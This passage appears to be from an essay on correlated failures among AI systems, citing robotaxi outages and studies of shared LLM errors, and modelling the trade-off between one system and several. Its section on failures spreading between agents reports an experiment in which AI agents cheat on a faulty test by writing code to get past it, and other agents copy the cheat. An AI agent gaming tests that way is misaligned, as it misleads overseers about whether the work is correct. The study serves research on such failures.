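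On 31 March 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze simultaneously in the streets of Wuhan, China. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that police suspected a system failure and that nobody was hurt.

The shared component can also be a team of people. In December 2025, a power cut darkened roughly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and The Next Web (2026) reports that they began sending confirmation requests to the company's response team. So many requests arrived at once that they overwhelmed the team. Testing one car at one dead traffic light would not have revealed this problem.

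### Similar mistakes in separate models

Buying from several companies protects users only if the companies' products don't fail in the same way. Software engineers hoped to achieve this with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the output that most versions agree on. But in an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written versions often failed on the same inputs.

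*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with twelve language models in place of human teams. The models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When one model wrote all the versions, that share fell below 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

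Researchers had earlier raised a similar worry about hiring. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked whether the same applicants would then be rejected everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas on more than 350 language models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies.

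The 60% figure covers only cases where both models failed, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. The two rates can differ greatly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet all 15 models failed together on only 1.6% of the questions. A majority vote of the 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

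Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed together. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, but a statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1%. But Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails, as in the example of three people whose deaths were uncorrelated but not independent.

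How strongly models' failures are linked depends heavily on the task and on the versions compared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three companies' older models on 568 questions. The errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The errors of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 other tasks by how far their responses deviated from the standard. Claude's and Gemini's scores correlated at only 0.12, while those of eight other models correlated at 0.90 on average. A buyer who wants two models that fail independently therefore has to test them on the task they will be used for.

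Shared errors can also be inequitable. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers each picked a quarter of applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. The employers offer the same number of interviews in both cases, but when their judgments are linked, more of the rejections fall on the same people.

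### Failures that spread between agents

An AI agent is a model that can plan and take actions, such as writing and running code, with little human direction. Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so they can copy one another's bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code to get past the test, which its instructions forbade.

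Among agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

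All the agents in these networks ran the same model, and cheating could also spread from one to another. A different model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so mixing several models in a network might slow the spread. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts.

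### One system or ten

A simple model shows what a planner gains by dividing users among several systems. It is a new, unpublished illustration that uses only the standard rules for means and variances.

Let n people be divided equally among k systems. In a given year, each system fails with probability p, independently of the others, and a failure kills everyone who uses it. Each person uses one system, so everyone's risk is p and the expected number of deaths is np, whatever the value of k. Each system causes n/k deaths with probability p and otherwise none, which has a variance of (n/k)² × p(1 − p). Adding up k independent systems gives a total variance of

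n²p(1 − p)/k.

The table applies this to a million people with p equal to one in a million. There is one expected death in every row.

| Number of systems | Each person's risk | Chance that anybody dies | Deaths if one system fails | Variance of the death count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | about 100,000 |
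| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 63% | 1 | about 1 |

Adding systems also makes the death count less catastrophic in the strict sense. Suppose there are eleven systems and we ignore one at random. The proportion of the remaining ten that fail equals the proportion of all eleven that fail, plus random noise that averages zero. By Rothschild and Stiglitz's result, the death count with ten systems is therefore a mean-preserving spread of the count with eleven.

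Ten systems can give everyone equal risk, just as a single system can. If the ten are equally safe, everyone has the same risk whichever one they use. If some are safer than others, the planner can assign people at random, which gives everyone the same risk before the draw. Keeney's conflict doesn't arise here because nobody's risk changes, so a planner who also fears catastrophes can choose ten systems without giving up any equality.

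Other planners would choose the single system. Ten systems make it ten times as likely that somebody dies, so a planner with the convex function u(d) = −√d gets an average utility of about −0.0032 from them, compared with −0.001 from one system. The single system also ranks higher under Fleurbaey's criterion if the million users are the only people counted, because the criterion ranks a shared fate above an unequal one. These are possible reasons to put everyone on one system, but a wish for equal individual risks is not a reason to do so. It is easy to mistake it for one in Keeney's model, because there the wish implies a convex u, and a planner with a convex u prefers the single system.

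Safety limits can also fail to separate the two arrangements. A regulator who caps only individual risk, at one in a million a year, would accept both. Under a societal limit with a slope of −1, like the withdrawn British line, they would be equally bad if the regulator extended the line to such large accidents. Under the steeper Dutch line, the single system would exceed the limit by a factor ten times as large as the ten systems would.

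The assumption that a failure kills every user is far harsher than anything in the Waymo recalls. Suppose instead that a system has a 1 in 100 chance of a defect that would give each user an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Everyone's total risk is still one in a million. With one system, the defect would kill about 100 of the million users, and the variance in deaths is 100. With ten systems that have separate defects, the variance is about 11. Dividing the users still reduces the variance, but a failure would kill far fewer people than under the original assumption.

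### Systems of unequal quality

A second supplier may be less safe than the first. Suppose system A fails with probability one in a million and system B with probability three in a million, and each failure again kills all of that system's users. The last column gives the average of d², which a planner with u(d) = −d² wants to keep low.

| Share of the million users on A and B | Expected deaths | Average of d² |
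|---|---|---|
| All on A | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Three quarters on A, one quarter on B | 1.5 | 750,000 |
| Half on each | 2 | 1,000,000 |

A planner who counts only expected deaths puts everybody on A. The catastrophe-averse planner puts a quarter of users on B, accepting 50% more expected deaths in return for smaller disasters. In general, this planner gives B a share of p_A/(p_A + p_B), which is never zero. Even if B were 100 times as dangerous as A, about 1% of users would get it, and expected deaths would almost double. That would be very hard to justify to the users given B, which is a reason to set a minimum standard for every system before dividing users among them.

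The same trade-off arises if having more suppliers means that each system is tested less. With u(d) = −d², ten equally good systems are better than one as long as each is less than ten times as likely to fail as the single system. At that limit, there would be ten expected deaths instead of one.

Unequal quality also makes equal risk harder to maintain. If a quarter of users are randomly assigned to B, everyone has a risk of 1.5 in a million before the draw. Afterwards, B's users have a risk of three in a million and A's users have a risk of one in a million. A planner who thinks that only people's chances before the draw matter need do nothing more. A planner who wants risks to stay equal could rotate people between the systems, so that everyone uses B for a quarter of the year. If people have to buy access instead, and A costs more, the poor are likely to end up with B, and the risks are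 unequal from the start.

### Flaws that suppliers share

Ten companies might train their models on the same faulty data or rely on the same cloud service. Suppose a share c of each system's risk comes from a flaw that would make all ten fail together, while the rest comes from separate flaws. Everyone's risk is still p. When p is very small, c is almost exactly the correlation between any two systems' failures, and the variance of the death count is approximately

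n²p × [1 + (k − 1)c]/k.

This is the standard formula for an average of equally correlated quantities, applied here to fatal failures. It implies that k systems reduce the variance only as much as k/[1 + (k − 1)c] independent systems would. The table gives the results for ten systems and a million people.

| Share of risk from the common flaw | Equivalent number of independent systems | Variance | Chance that all million die |
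|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100,000 | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 10% | 5.3 | 190,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 1.8 | 550,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 100% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Even a small flaw shared by all the systems largely determines the chance of the worst outcome. If the shared flaw accounts for 10% of the risk, ten systems have about a fifth of the variance of a single system. But the chance that everybody dies is still a tenth of what it would be with one system, whereas it would be practically zero if the systems failed independently.

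Adding suppliers can't further reduce the chance that everyone dies. Going from ten systems to 20 lowers the variance from 190,000 to 145,000, but that chance stays at 1 in 10 million. Halving the common flaw's share of the risk to 5%, and replacing the other half with separate risks, lowers the variance by the same amount and also halves the chance that everyone dies. A planner who mainly fears losing everybody therefore gains more from finding what the suppliers have in common than from adding new ones.

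The correlations found in studies of language models may not be the right values for c. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 estimates are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones, and by the same formula ten systems would be equivalent to about 1.6. These were ordinary errors on estimation questions, whereas a fatal failure is much rarer and also depends on hardware, safeguards and whether a person can step in. Its correlation across suppliers could be far lower than 0.59, or higher if they all rely on the same safeguard.

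### Unknown links

Fatal failures are so rare that a planner may never have enough data to estimate c. Suppose the planner knows that each system fails with probability one in a million but knows nothing about how the failures are linked. With one system, the variance is about a million. With ten, it could be anywhere from about 100,000, if no two ever fail together, to about a million, if they always fail together.

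Using ten systems therefore leaves the planner less certain about the death count, but none of the new possibilities is more catastrophic than the single system. In the worst case, all ten always fail together, which has the same effect as putting everyone on one system. Blanchet and colleagues found that equalizing risks makes the worst case worse, but that doesn't happen here because each person's risk is the same with one system as with ten. As long as that holds, even a planner who considers only the worst case loses nothing by dividing the users.

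A common flaw links failures without changing anyone's risk, but failures that spread between systems raise everyone's risk. Suppose a million people are divided among ten systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance of starting a failure, and any failure spreads to all the others. Each person's risk is then about 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of deaths is about ten, with every failure killing all million people. Any planner who prefers fewer deaths should instead choose a single system with the same one-in-a-million chance of failure.

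A single system can become the better choice even if failures don't always spread between separate systems. Suppose a failure either reaches all the other systems or stays where it started. With u(d) = −d², the single system is better once the chance of spreading exceeds 1 in 11. At that chance, the ten connected systems also have about 1.8 expected deaths instead of one. Before dividing users among suppliers, a planner therefore needs to check whether the systems read one another's output or act on one another's instructions, and whether operators can cut those connections when a system fails.
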